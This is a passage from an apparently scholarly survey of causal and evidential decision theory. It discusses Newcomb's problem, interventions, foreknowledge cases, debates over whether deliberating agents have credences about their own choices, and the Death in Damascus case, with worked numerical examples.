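Taking one box is therefore worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, the same values that imaging gave. The values match because, as Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* proves, the probabilities after an intervention are always imaging probabilities in models without causal loops.

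Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, derive both supposing as news and supposing as change from a single causal model. Alice works in an office where a fire would heat the building and probably set off the alarm, and the alarm would probably lead to an evacuation. The alarm goes off in 98% of fires, and also 15% of the time when there is no fire. Her credences are:

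| | Before supposing anything | Supposing as news that the alarm goes off | Supposing a change that makes it go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Heat | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| Evacuation | 0.160 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Alice can also suppose something partially, by raising her credence in the alarm to, say, 0.8 instead of 1. Her credence in a fire then rises to 0.025 if she supposes this as news, but stays at 0.005 if she supposes it as a change. Her credence in an evacuation becomes 0.786 either way. The rule for partially supposing a change is new, while philosophers already had rules for the other three kinds of supposition.

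Gebharter and colleagues argue that imaging needs a causal model to guide it, because without one it can turn any set of credences into any other. Their own imaging rule produces the right total credences, but it spreads every world's credence in the same proportions, so most of the credence in a world with a fire moves to worlds without one. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defines a rule that produces the same totals but keeps fixed, in each world, everything the supposed event doesn't influence. This is closer to what we mean when we ask what would have happened in that world.

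### Is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used interventions to give a new diagnosis of the dispute between evidentialists and causalists. They proposed that both can use Jeffrey's formula, weighting outcomes by their probability conditional on something the agent does. An evidentialist conditions on the act. A causalist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about, represented as an extra variable with an arrow into the choice and none into it. The Causal Markov Condition implies that this variable is independent of the prediction, so an agent who conditions on the intervention should take both boxes. On this diagnosis, the two sides agree about what rationality requires but disagree about whether people intervene when they decide. Pearl also endorsed using interventions in decision theory, and Hitchcock developed the approach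 further in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

The proposal allows a two-boxer to accept that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off, which Stern calls a truism in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*. But Meek and Glymour did not say whether an agent should regard herself as intervening. The agent in Newcomb's problem seems to have good reason not to. Her choice has ordinary causes, the predictor has been foreseeing the choices of people like her for years, and she has no evidence that she is an exception. Stern grants all this in *The Chances of Choices* and offers the interventionist a reply. On this reply, a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the model, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but should choose as if she were. But it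 is hard to see why she should care what would be best in a situation she is almost sure she is not in.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three objections to treating options as interventions. The first is that an intervention may not be available. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because he can't observe that disposition perfectly. Then nothing outside the model is left to set her choice. She still has a decision to make, just as a robot would if its program determined what it did.

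His second objection concerns events that do qualify as interventions. If random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes made her reach for one box, they would be independent of her disposition, as the definition requires. But she would have no control over them, so their consequences would be no guide to what she should do.

The third objection, which Schwarz takes from Stern, is that the Causal Markov Condition applies to objective chances and not to an agent's credences. Suppose one forecaster, Jim, puts tomorrow's chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, while another, Kim, puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right about both chances and that neither event influences the other, and you think Jim and Kim are equally likely to be right. If you then learn that it is raining in New Orleans, your credence that Jim is right should rise from 1/2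 to 2/3, and your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. Similarly, an agent's intervention can be evidence about the chances, and so about things it does not influence. In Schwarz's example, an agent's credence in an outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when she conditions on an intervention that has no effect on it.

Stern's solution is to set stricter conditions on what counts as a genuine choice. One possible condition, which he calls chance transparency, is that the agent is certain of her chance of choosing each option. This deals with the forecasters, since her choice can't then favour one hypothesis about the chances over another. A stronger condition, chance indifference, is that she has the same chance of choosing every option. Few of our decisions can be like that, because upbringing and character incline us one way or the other. Stern accepts that readers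 may find these conditions too demanding, and says that such readers would have the beginnings of a new argument against CDT.

A causalist can avoid this problem more easily by treating the intervention as a step in a calculation, not as an event the agent believes will occur. Pearl's notation, do(A), is usually read this way. When the agent removes the arrow into her choice from the causal graph, she is only working out what depends on that choice. A historian can likewise ask what would have happened if Oswald had missed without thinking that anything interfered with his aim. The agent should also average over the causal models she thinks possible, weighting each by her present credence in it, as Stern proposed in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017). Her choice then can't count as evidence for one model over another.

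Schwarz thinks that once we average in this way, we no longer need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, we can use one model where the million is certainly in the box and another where it certainly isn't. Conditioning on the ordinary act within each model then favours taking both boxes. The models serve as Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and the agent needs no special view of her own will.

### Inclinations and individual differences

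Sometimes an agent learns something from her own inclination to act that she wouldn't learn if someone else imposed the act on her. Suppose a casino has two slot machines and can detect which one a gambler is inclined to play. It sets that machine to pay out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Half the gamblers are inclined to play each machine.

Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability 0.1. If an experimenter assigned gamblers to machines at random, each machine would pay out with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the two interventions would do equally well. But a gambler who notices she is inclined to play the left machine can work out that the right one would pay her with probability 0.5.

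*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) studies agents that take their initially intended actions into account in this way. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The paper distinguishes three activities: seeing which things occur together, doing something and observing its effects, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The gambler's question belongs to the third, because it combines what she was going to do with the result of doing something else.

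The casino is not a counterexample to CDT, because the gambler already knows her inclination when she chooses. She should condition on it first and then consider each act as an intervention. The evidentialist reply known as the "tickle defence" similarly conditions on the smoker's known desire to smoke. The casino example does show that averages from a controlled experiment can be a poor guide for someone who knows more about herself than the experimenter did.

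Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a new theory around this difference between an individual and a population. In his models, everything about a person that the equations leave unexplained goes into a set of background factors, written ε, and an agent is one particular setting of those factors. U(a, ε) is the utility that this agent would get if an intervention set her act to a. On his definitions, an EDT agent chooses the act with the highest average utility among people who in fact perform it. A CDT agent chooses the act that would have the highest average if everyone performed it. Personal decision theory uses the agent's own case:

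choose the act a that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

Here m is the agent's subjective model of the world, and the formula gives the utility she expects for herself on that model.

To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one of them, perhaps through education. Each theory is scored by the average utility that would result. Suppose smoking would suit 60% of people and abstaining the other 40%, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the act that suits them and 0 from the other. If they all follow CDT, as Sjölander defines it, they all smoke and the average is 0.6. If they all follow personal decision theory, each does what suits them and the average is 1.

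He proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, assuming that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. The result is unsurprising because it depends mostly on the first assumption, which gives followers of personal decision theory more knowledge than followers of EDT or CDT. For a follower of personal decision theory, a correct model specifies exactly what utility each act would bring her, whereas followers of EDT and CDT need to be right only about averages.

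The comparison is also unfair to CDT as most philosophers understand it. Lewis's agent uses her own credences, including whatever she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some authors had the individual in mind from the start.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which decision theory a person follows, because her theory then affects what is in the box as well as what she takes. With a sufficiently accurate predictor, CDT and personal decision theory lead people to take both boxes, and EDT leads them to take one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction if everyone switched from EDT to CDT. CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That ratio is 0.001 with the usual prizes, so EDT scores higher whenever Δ is above 0.001. A two-boxer can accept this result, because it concerns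 which theory would be better to teach people before the prediction, and she is choosing after it.

### News from the future

Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin. It costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, a seer who has always been right tells you that the coin will land tails. If you weight the outcomes by the coin's chances, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and you should bet. If you weight them by what you now know, betting is worth −$50.

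Gallow counts a belief about the future as foreknowledge if the future events themselves caused you to have it. The seer might be a time traveller. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and he declined to give a verdict on the armour example. He found them difficult because he allowed news from the future to override the chances when we form beliefs, and so needed a reason why it should not also override them when we choose.

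Price (2011) presses this point against Lewis in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Lewis had said that perhaps only a subjectivist could understand objective chance. Price recommends a similarly modest subjectivism about causation, according to which an agent's evidence partly determines what she can cause. CDT and EDT would then not be rivals, but would be related much as chance and credence are.

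In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) extend the challenge to Newcomb's problem. If declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million in the box, even CDT would favour taking one box. They argue that causalists face a dilemma if they admit this could be the right view of the case.

An example that Gallow takes from a manuscript by Roberts illustrates Price's view. There are two presents under the Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of the presents, and your choice doesn't affect who gets which present. The seer tells you that the present you put the sticker on will contain the toy. If you want the toy, should you put the sticker on your own present?

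According to Gallow, Price holds that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Most causalists would say that Santa has already packed the presents, so the sticker has no effect on what he gave you. They can also object that if causation follows an agent's evidence this closely, CDT no longer offers an alternative to EDT.

Hitchcock also recommends putting the sticker on your own present, but without changing the causal facts. For him, the order of two steps matters. Suppose that before the seer spoke, you thought the toy was equally likely to be in either present.

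- *Evidence first, then intervention.* The seer's report leaves two possibilities: the toy and the sticker are both on your side, or both on your sister's. If these are equally likely, your credence that you have the toy is 0.5. Intervening on the sticker doesn't move the toy, so it remains 0.5 wherever you put the sticker.
- *Intervention first, then evidence.* You suppose that you put the sticker on your own present, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either. You then take account of the report that the stickered present contains the toy, and your credence that it is yours rises to 1. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your sister's present, it falls to 0.

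The order makes no difference with ordinary evidence, but it matters here because the seer's report is about a common effect of Santa's choice and yours. Gallow defends the first order, on which you have no reason to prefer either present. He asks us to imagine that your sister is deciding instead, that she can put the sticker on her own present only by paying $90, and that you have looked inside both presents. Whatever you saw, you would think she was wasting her money.

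The example also counts against Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. Even if you are certain that placing the sticker is an intervention, conditioning on that act and on the report makes placing the sticker look valuable, although it has no influence on who gets the toy. EDT and CDT therefore still disagree when both sides accept that choices are interventions.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern makes a similar criticism of Hitchcock, using an example from Nevin Climenhaga. Tonight a burglar will pick one of the thousand houses in your neighbourhood at random and break in. An infallible crystal ball shows you your front door lying flat tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. If you use Hitchcock's order, your credence that the burglar will come to your house is about 1/1000 if you kick the door down and very high if you don't.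 By this reasoning you should kick it down, although doing so does nothing to keep the burglar away.

Stern's remedy is to treat the foreknown fact as the result of an intervention too. You suppose that something independent sets the door to "down", and delete the arrows to the door from your kick and the burglar. Kicking then gives you no evidence about the burglary, so you have no reason to hurt your foot. Stern justifies this by requiring a genuine choice to be independent of everything the agent already has evidence about, an idea he traces to Frank Ramsey.

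This gives the right advice about kicking, but it discards what you learned from the crystal ball about the burglar. Suppose a third option is to spend $10 moving $5,000 worth of jewellery to a friend's house. On Stern's method your credence in a burglary stays at 1/1000, so moving the jewellery saves an expected $5 and isn't worth the $10. Yet if you don't expect to kick the door, you have excellent evidence that the burglar is coming.

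Gallow has a simpler objection. You can take either $1 or $100, and the seer tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold the prediction fixed when you imagine taking the $1, the two options look equally good. But if you took the $1, the prediction would be false. If you find yourself reaching for the $1, you should begin to doubt that you heard the seer correctly.

Gallow applies the rule that settled Morgenbesser's case to the bet on the fair coin, holding fixed how the coin lands because your bet has no influence on it. Betting is therefore worth −$50 and you should decline, as almost everyone agrees. The probability that a result would occur if you acted is not always its chance, and foreknowledge only makes this more obvious.

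If your choice does influence the outcome, you learn much less from foreknowledge. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads with chance 2/3, or a white one, which lands tails with chance 2/3. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you win and lose nothing. The seer says that the coin you flip will land tails. You know only how the coin you actually flip will land, so you can't conclude that you would lose $90 by flipping the black one. If you actually flip the white coin, you have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed, and flipping the black one would have had an expected value of 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30.

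Let c be your credence that you will flip the black coin. The expected value of flipping it is −90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c dollars, and the expected value of flipping the white coin is 0. According to CDT, you should therefore flip the white coin if c is above 1/4 and the black coin if c is below 1/4. The more confident you are that you will follow CDT's advice, the worse that advice looks. Gallow thinks this is a real problem for CDT, but that foreknowledge isn't the source of it, because the same problem can arise with a predictor who has no access to the future.

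## Uncertainty about one's own choice

In the example of the two coins, CDT's advice depends on c, your credence that you will flip the black one. This is an act credence, the credence an agent has, while still deliberating, that she will choose a given option. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities that the calculations so far have used. For an agent in Newcomb's problem who is thinking about taking one box, the three are:

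- her credence that she will take one box
- her credence that the million is there, given that she takes one box
- her credence that the million would be there if she took one box

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If her act credence for one box is a, her credence in the million is 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a), or 0.01 + 0.98a. Here are the results for two values of a:

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
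|---|---|---|
| Credence in the million, given that she takes one box | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Credence in the million, given that she takes both | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credence that the million would be there, whichever she took | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Causal value of one box | $500,000 | $892,000 |
| Causal value of both boxes | $501,000 | $893,000 |

The conditional credences stay the same, so EDT still compares $990,000 with $11,000. Her credence in the million rises because she now thinks it more likely that the predictor expected her to take one box. Under CDT, this raises the expected value of both options equally, so taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead. Decision dependence is this tendency of an agent's credences about the world to shift with her act credences. It never changes which option CDT ranks first in Newcomb's problem, but it does in the coin example, and such cases raise serious problems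 for CDT.

The agent can't earn the extra $392,000 by making herself more confident that she will take one box, because her confidence doesn't affect what is in the box. If the argument for CDT convinces her and a falls almost to 0, the value of taking both boxes falls to about $11,000. One-boxers may see this as a serious objection to CDT, but a causalist will say that she has lost nothing and has only had bad news about a box that was already closed.

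All of this assumes that a deliberating agent has act credences, which some philosophers deny.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of this idea. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no credence at all. Several philosophers, including Jeffrey, accepted the weak thesis. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Levi applies it only to the choice an agent is making now, so she can still have credences about her future choices and about other people's choices.

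Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that Rabinowicz's weak thesis is not weak enough, because a proposition can have probability 0 without being ruled out. In an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, for example, the probability that the proportion of heads never settles at one half is 0, but it could happen. Levi's own weak thesis requires only that each option be a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's full beliefs don't exclude it. So he objects to the agent being certain that she won't choose an option, whatever probability she assigns to it.

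Levi also accepts that an agent can coherently have credences about her own acts. But he says she should not use them to calculate expected values or set her bets, and that without this use they are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

The strong thesis also rules out credences about anything the agent thinks is correlated with her choice. Suppose her credence in the million is 0.892, and her conditional credences in it are 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Then her credence that she will take one box has to be (0.892 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01) = 0.9. So if she has no act credence, she can't have a credence in the million either. Hájek gives an everyday example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that she will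 worry.

### Betting on one's own choice

One traditional way to measure credences is by bets. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and on this view so is her credence. Spohn argued in 1977 that the method breaks down for an agent's own acts. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, the argument is roughly this:

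1. An agent's credence in a proposition is her betting rate for it.
2. She will accept a bet on one of her options whenever the winnings would make that option the best.
3. Whether they would do so depends on her net gain, which is the prize minus the price, and not on the ratio of price to prize.
4. So she has no betting rate for her options, and therefore no credence in them.

Suppose white wine is worth 4 units more to her than red. If a bet on red costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by winning, so she should take the bet and drink the red. If it costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of payout to cost is the same but she gains only 2, so she should decline.

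Rabinowicz objects that the second step assumes she is certain that she will drink the red once she has bet on it. She could be certain of that if she were certain that she would act rationally. But then, as long as she could work out which act is rational, she would also be certain what she would choose when nobody offers a bet, which is inconsistent with the weak thesis.

A modified argument avoids this assumption. Offering her a bet on red makes her more likely to drink red, so her response can't measure the credence she had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but thinks it shows only that betting rates are sometimes a bad measure of credence, and doesn't show that the agent has no credence about her choice. Hájek agrees, and points out that the same problem arises for events that aren't choices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million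 dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would reveal an act credence without altering it. The agent commits to a bet that she will drink red, at a set price, without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell the bet, so the commitment gives her no motive to choose either wine. Suppose her credence that she will drink red is 0.6 and the prize is 10. At a price of 6, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 5, buying has an expected value of 1 and selling −1. If she judges the commitment by the worse of the two, she will accept it only at a price of 6, which is her credence multiplied by the prize. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of which side they will have to take. The result also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under such ignorance, and by Levi's own rule she should refuse.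 Still, the example shows that act credences could have some connection with betting.

Levi's betting argument is different, and relies on the weak thesis:

1. An agent prefers white wine to red, and someone offers her a bet on white. She now has four options, because she can combine either wine with accepting or refusing the bet.
2. As long as the price is no higher than the prize, drinking white and accepting the bet is at least as good as anything else she can do. So her betting rate for white is 1.
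3. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will choose white.
4. By the weak thesis, red is then not one of her options.
5. In general, her options would include only what it is rational to choose, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.
6. Such principles must sometimes rule something out. So she should not have credences of this kind about her choice.

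Rabinowicz disputes the second step. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent may be willing to drink white wine and bet that she will, without being willing to pay as much as the prize for the bet considered on its own. Levi answers that she controls both the wine and the bet, so she can't have such doubts. If she considers the bet on its own, she is treating the wine as something she isn't deciding.

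Levi is right about his own example, but his answer makes the third step harder to accept. If she will pay the full prize because she can make sure of winning, the price reflects her preference and her control over the wine, and we can't infer from it how confident she was that she would choose white. Levi says he always meant the argument to be conditional on the assumption that betting rates and credences coincide. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept the first two steps without accepting the third.

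Hájek also objects to the later steps. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never that good. Even if she is certain of it, she may not yet know which option is rational, and deliberation is how she finds out. If Levi means an ideal agent who sees the answer at once, she has no need to deliberate, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. Finally, "available" can mean that an agent is able to do something or that her beliefs leave it open. A diner who is certain that he will order red is still able to order white. Schwarz's account of options also uses the first sense, since it depends on what an agent would do if her beliefs and desires were different.

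### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he thought explained the appeal of the strong thesis:

1. An agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable or improbable it is that she will choose it.
2. So neither her choices nor her preferences reveal her act credences.
3. A model of her decision should contain only the beliefs and desires that her choices and preferences reveal.
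4. So it should not contain act credences.

Rabinowicz replies that act credences are harmless, so even if they were useless, that would be no reason to get rid of them. Suppose that yesterday an agent had good evidence for a credence of 0.7 that she would order white today. She still has that evidence when she opens the menu, and starting to deliberate doesn't discredit it. Act credences might even help her, because she can spend less time thinking about an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. They can also explain why some people waver, when leaning towards one option changes their view of the world in a way that favours another. Spohn answered in correspondence that the last two points treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which he thinks it is not.

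Hájek quotes a reply by Edward Elliott, who points out that in Savage's theory, an agent's preferences about states of the world, such as whether it rains, play no role in her choice of act, yet we don't infer that she has no such preferences.

Hájek also thinks the strong thesis has very implausible consequences. Suppose that in the afternoon his credence that he will have red wine with dinner is 1/2. According to the thesis, this credence should disappear at seven o'clock, when he begins to deliberate, and a new one should appear when he has decided. But credences are supposed to change in response to evidence, and at seven he has learned nothing new. He also seems able to compare the probabilities of his options while he deliberates. He is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have red wine followed by port than to drink a shot of petrol.

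Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps in credence are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and no other figure is yet correct. The example makes temporary gaps look less strange, but Marple has new evidence to think about and the diner does not. Liu and Price accept this difference and offer a separate explanation of why deliberation should interrupt a credence.

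Whether act credences are useful also depends on the decision theory. Savage's theory doesn't use them, but Jeffrey's requires them because it calculates a credence given A by dividing by the credence in A. If the credence in A is zero or missing, the theory gives no value for A. An evidentialist can avoid this, as Spohn himself suggested, by treating conditional credences as basic, so that the agent has credences given each option but none in the options themselves.

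However, an agent's conditional credences can determine her act credences. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the prediction is 99% likely to be right given either choice, and also that her choice is 99% likely to match the prediction given either prediction. If a is her credence that she will take one box and m is her credence that the million is in the opaque box, then m = 0.01 + 0.98a and a = 0.01 + 0.98m, so both must be 0.5. To avoid having an act credence, she must have no opinion about one of these two kinds of reliability.

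CDT can evaluate an option with an act credence of zero if it uses Stalnaker's formula or imaging, because both use the agent's credences in worlds where she chooses something else. This doesn't work with Lewis's formula, which conditions on the act.

CDT still requires act credences in some decisions. Hájek, crediting Hedden, points out that a causalist needs credences in dependency hypotheses, and these fix her act credences whenever she thinks the hypotheses are correlated with her choice. She needs neither kind of credence in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the chance that the million is there. But she does need them in the coin example, where flipping the black coin is better only if c is below 1/4.

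Levi goes further and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, or that it shows a conflict between CDT and its rivals. He takes the predictor's record to show how likely each choice is given each prediction. To work out how likely each prediction is given each choice, the agent would need credences in the predictions, and those would give her act credences. But the conflict remains even if Levi is right about act credences, because the usual version of the problem states how likely the predictor is to be right given each choice. If these conditional credences are basic, an evidentialist can recommend taking one box without using any act credence, while a causalist recommends taking both by dominance.

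### Freedom and the view from inside

Another argument appeals to freedom. Joyce took Levi to hold that a deliberating agent can't see herself as free with respect to an act she is trying to predict. Jennie Louise discusses an argument for a similar conclusion without fully endorsing it. Hájek sets it out as follows:

1. To deliberate about what to do, an agent must presuppose that she can act on her reasons.
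2. To predict what she will do, or to give it a credence, she must presuppose that she is merely an object, subject to causes outside her control.
3. So an agent who deliberates and has act credences makes incompatible presuppositions, which is irrational.

Hájek rejects the second premise. A friend can think you will probably order the red without believing that you lack free will. She may have predicted this by imagining your reasons. If she can predict your choice without denying that you are an agent, so can you. Price argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that the agent usually has more evidence than anyone else, because she remembers her past choices and can feel which way she is leaning.

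Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek dismisses the argument too quickly, and uses two examples from Berislav Marušić. In one, you are thinking of running a marathon, but you have kept only about 30% of your past exercise resolutions. In the other, you would certainly keep up the training, but you can run only if you win a place in a lottery, which you have a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But unlike winning a lottery, keeping up your training is something you can decide to do. If you treated your persistence as a matter of chance, you would be wrong about what is up to you, and you might give up as a result.

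Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. Someone who wants to stop smoking should still take account of how often people fail, perhaps by arranging support. This is a sensible view of resolutions, but it does little to support the strong thesis. The 30% concerns whether you will keep training over the coming months, and Levi allows credences about future choices, though not about whether you will make the resolution now.

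### Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis

Joyce agreed with Spohn that act credences play no part in justifying a choice. In his view, "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. But he thought act credences were needed to explain how a choice comes about. An agent who regards an act as under her control believes that deciding on it would bring it about, and she reaches a decision by becoming increasingly confident that she will decide that way.

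This looks like wishful thinking, because her confidence grows without any new evidence about herself. Joyce, like David Velleman, answers that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If an agent is sure that believing she will decide on A would make it true, and that believing she won't would make that true, she is free to adopt either belief, because the evidence will support whichever she adopts. Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis therefore says that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her present acts to her prior evidence about what she will do. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem learns that 90% of people like her take one box. An onlooker should have a credence of about 0.9 that she will too, but on Joyce's view she need not.

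Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this is Levi's view in other words. They begin with Frank Ramsey, who defined credences by an agent's choices among gambles. They compare his model to a row of switches that the agent can set as she likes. The pattern she chooses reveals her credences about the rest of the world. If we try to measure her credence that she will turn on a particular switch by offering a gamble on it, we only attach a prize to that switch. So Ramsey's model has no room for credences about present choices. Ramsey said that whether to do something is not an "intellectual problem" for the person deciding, because she can make it true or false instead of having to discover which it is.

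According to Liu and Price, Joyce differs from Ramsey and Levi mainly in what he calls a belief. For Joyce, an intention includes a belief about what one will do, so an agent's credence that she will perform an act rises as her intention to perform it grows stronger. Ramsey and Levi use "belief" and "prediction" for states governed by ordinary evidence, so they don't count intentions as either. Levi would accept that agents form intentions, and Joyce agrees that earlier evidence does not govern them.

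Self-fulfilment alone can't explain why an agent isn't bound by evidence about her own choice. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence printed on each face that is true if that face lands up. The sentence that lands face up is true because it landed that way, but we can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. They find a better explanation in what Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examine your state of mind. Likewise, if the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast this morning, you consider whether to have it, and you learn what you will do by deciding. If she asks whether you expect to have toast tomorrow, you might answer from your past behaviour instead. On this account, Joyce's thesis is too weak, because it suggests that an agent may ignore the evidence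 about her choice if she likes, when in deliberating she has already stopped treating the choice as a matter for evidence.

Liu and Price make a good case that Joyce and Levi describe deliberation in much the same way. But whether they call a growing intention a credence matters for decision theory. If it is a credence, it combines with the agent's other credences in the usual way, so an agent who is 0.9 of the way to taking one box should have a credence of 0.892 in the million. If it isn't, she has no such credence. This doesn't change CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, but in the coin example it determines whether CDT gives any advice.

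### Control as desirability tracking

Jeffrey's theory can give an agent credences about her acts, but it doesn't explain what makes some propositions acts and others not, so the modeller has to supply the list of options. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (dissertation, University of California, Irvine, 2023), Herrmann tries to derive the list from the agent's own credences and desires. On this account, an agent sees something as under her control if her credence in it tracks how desirable she finds it.

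Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The Titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He wants to fight if Apollo is alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. The prophetess Phoebe, who is never wrong, may tell him whether Artemis is coming. If she ignores him, he will fight. To add some numbers, suppose his credence is 0.3 that she will say Artemis is coming, 0.3 that she will say Artemis is not coming, and 0.4 that she will ignore him. His credence that he will fight is then 0.7. He is uncertain about his choice only because he is uncertain about what he will learn.

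Herrmann's condition for complete control applies to a partition, such as "Hyperion fights" and "Hyperion doesn't fight". Leaving out some technical detail, it requires two things for each member of the partition:

1. There is something the agent might learn that would make this member more desirable than all the others. (For the option she would take by default, this may be nothing at all.)
2. Given that she learns it, her credence in this member is 1.

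The condition also fails if she might learn something that makes one member the most desirable without her credence in that member becoming 1. Hyperion's choice meets the condition, but tomorrow's weather doesn't, because learning that he would be better off with rain doesn't make him expect rain.

A weaker condition covers cases where an agent can try to take an option but may fail. It requires her credence that she will take the better option to be higher given that she learns the relevant fact than given only that the fact is true. Suppose Artemis is as likely to come as not, whether or not Phoebe answers, and Hyperion succeeds in doing what he attempts 90% of the time. His credence that he won't fight is then 0.9 given that he learns Artemis is coming, but 0.58 given only that Artemis is coming, since Phoebe may not tell him.

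Herrmann presents this as a middle position in the debate about prediction. An agent needs act credences to see herself as choosing, contrary to the strong thesis, but none of them can be 0 or 1 while she still has a decision to make, as the weak thesis holds. If she is certain that nothing she could learn or work out would change her preference, and that she will act on that preference, she already has credence 1 in one option and has nothing left to decide. Hájek's diner, who is certain he will order red but can still order white, would not accept that white is no longer an option.

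Herrmann leaves open whether the condition is sufficient for an agent to see herself as in control, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Suppose a patient and her doctor are waiting for the same test results, and the patient is certain that the doctor will give her whichever treatment the results show to be best for her. For each treatment, some result would make it the most desirable, and if she learns that result, she will be certain that she will receive that treatment. Her credences therefore track desirability perfectly, even though she knows that the doctor will make the choice.

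## Choices that look worse once you expect to make them

In the seer's example, CDT advises you to flip the black coin only if you probably won't flip it. Gibbard and Harper had described a starker case in their 1978 paper, in which each option looks worse once the agent expects to take it.

### The man who met Death

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) traces versions of this story back to the ninth century.

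To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which he draws up weeks in advance from very reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if he is in the city listed in the book. He knows all this and has to decide whether to stay or go.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the predictions be right 99% of the time, whichever city people choose. If p is the man's act credence for going to Aleppo, his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p. He survives in Aleppo only if the book says Damascus, and in Damascus only if it says Aleppo. The causal values are therefore:

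- Go to Aleppo: 1 − (0.01 + 0.98p) = 0.99 − 0.98p
- Stay in Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98p

| p | Go to Aleppo | Stay in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.892 |

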